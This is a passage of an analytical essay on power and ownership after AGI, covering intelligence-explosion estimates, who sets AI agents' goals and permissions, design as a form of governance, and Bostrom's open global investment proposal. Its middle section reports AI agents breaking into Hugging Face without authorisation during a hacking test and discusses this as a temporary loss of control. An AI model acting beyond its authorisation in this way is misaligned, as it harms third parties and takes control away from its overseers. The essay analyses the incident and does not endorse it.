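The scenario depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the crucial number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and peters out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks the recent value of *r* has about an even chance of being above 1. But the supply of chips could not grow much during a very fast acceleration, and AI systems would have to generate their own data, so he puts the chance of such an intelligence explosion at only 5–10%. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely. The evidence is not good enough to settle this, and much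 of the disagreement about property after AGI depends on the answer. After a slow advance, many powerful parties would need rules for dealing with one another, whereas a fast enough advance would leave a single party with no need for such rules.

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. This is the Weberian view of the company in the opening puzzle. But the government would have to act before the company's advantage became too large. If it acted too late, the company's legal owners might not benefit either, because a chief executive whom the AGI obeyed could ignore the board and the shareholders.

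### Who decides what the systems do

Perhaps, then, power lies with whoever sets an AI system's goals and limits. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, applies Weber's definitions of power and domination to software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Shariff argues that an agent has no ambition, which makes it a perfect instrument for the people who choose its objective, its permissions and the records it consults. Suppose a company's rules say that the finance director must approve any invoice above $10,000, but an engineer lets the agent approve invoices up to $100,000. The engineer has taken away most of the finance director's authority, though she keeps her title. Shariff recommends that independent auditors check such settings. He also proposes a way to measure the gap between official and actual authority, but he has not yet tested it.

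These settings also affect people outside the company. *Agentic AI* (2026) treats optimisation targets, default settings and fee structures as political choices, because they help determine whose interests an agent serves. For example, a shopping agent might favour sellers who pay its maker a commission.

Lazar describes a form of control that fits Weber's scheme poorly. Meta put a four-foot boundary around users' avatars in its virtual world so that nobody could grope another user. People can break a law against groping and risk the penalty, but the boundary makes groping impossible, so there is no command to obey. Lazar makes a similar point about chatbots that refuse certain requests. Developers say they are aligning the models with human values. Lazar thinks this is partly true, but that they are also using the models to govern users.

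Control of design depends on ownership and force rather than replacing them as a basis of power. The engineer can change the spending limit because the company employs her, and the company can set its own limits because the state allows it to. In the dispute over Claude's design, Anthropic set restrictions as its owner, and the Pentagon used the government's powers to try to remove them. An engineer has power of her own only if she can change a system without her employer noticing, which is why secret loyalties are so dangerous in a coup.

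Shariff's argument also assumes that agents do what their designers set them to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI had not authorised the attack. It owned the agents, and the American government had authority over OpenAI, but neither prevented the break-in.

On Lazar's account, something very likely has power over others if it can substantially affect them, could have acted differently, and is not under anyone's effective control. The agents arguably met this test during the attack. They did not dominate anyone, and they still ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off, so OpenAI lost control of them for a time but kept the means to regain it. The incident also bears on Assadi's claim that it would be hard for AI systems to act together against people. These agents attacked together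 without permission, but they all belonged to one developer, whereas Assadi's claim is about systems of many different kinds.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes counting some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, only because they function as centres of power, not because they are conscious or deserve to be treated as persons. The break-in gives this some support, because an account that mentioned only OpenAI, Hugging Face and the government would leave out the systems that decided to attack. But an actor that one company can shut down is much weaker than the other three. It would become their equal only if it could obtain chips and electricity that nobody else could cut off.

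### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes to make ownership safer by spreading it. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors everywhere, including the governments and citizens of rival countries, could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom thinks the present system is fairly close to this, and Anthropic's sale of shares in November brought it a little closer.

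The plan relies on much the same reasoning as Assadi's. Powerful people who own part of an AGI company have a reason to defend its property rights, and foreign governments that share in the profits have less reason to sabotage it. This could work well on people, but it gives AI systems no stake, so it would not make them respect the shareholders' property. The developers would have to ensure that by other means.

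The promises are weak against a government willing to use force. Yukos's shareholders won their arbitration against Russia but could not make it pay. Bostrom also suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them if the host broke its word. He mentions hardware that several parties, acting together, could disable remotely. These measures would give outsiders effective power as well as a legal claim. They would also create more sites to defend, which can be difficult, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf showed.

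Widely held shares are a better answer to the problem of the landlords, because ordinary investors would own the new kind of capital from the start. But the more widely a company spreads its shares, the less control each shareholder has over the managers. Bostrom would also allow several classes of share, with illustrative figures ranging from one to 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes. They could outvote the public on every decision, even though the public would receive nearly all the dividends.

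If a single company got far enough ahead to rule the world, its shareholders would be the electorate, provided the chief executive still listened to them. Forethought objects that companies did not develop their governance rules to handle political power, and would prefer a project run by a coalition of democracies. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the US government would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He compares corporate and US ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, and at 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

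This comparison is fair for money but weaker for control, because American voters can remove a president whatever they earn, while a shareholder with ten shares can't remove anyone. In one version of Bostrom's plan, governments also help a single company gain a big lead by holding back its competitors and letting it buy them, which would make it more likely that one board ended up ruling everyone else. The version with several companies avoids this, and customers or governments that fell out with one company could still turn to another.
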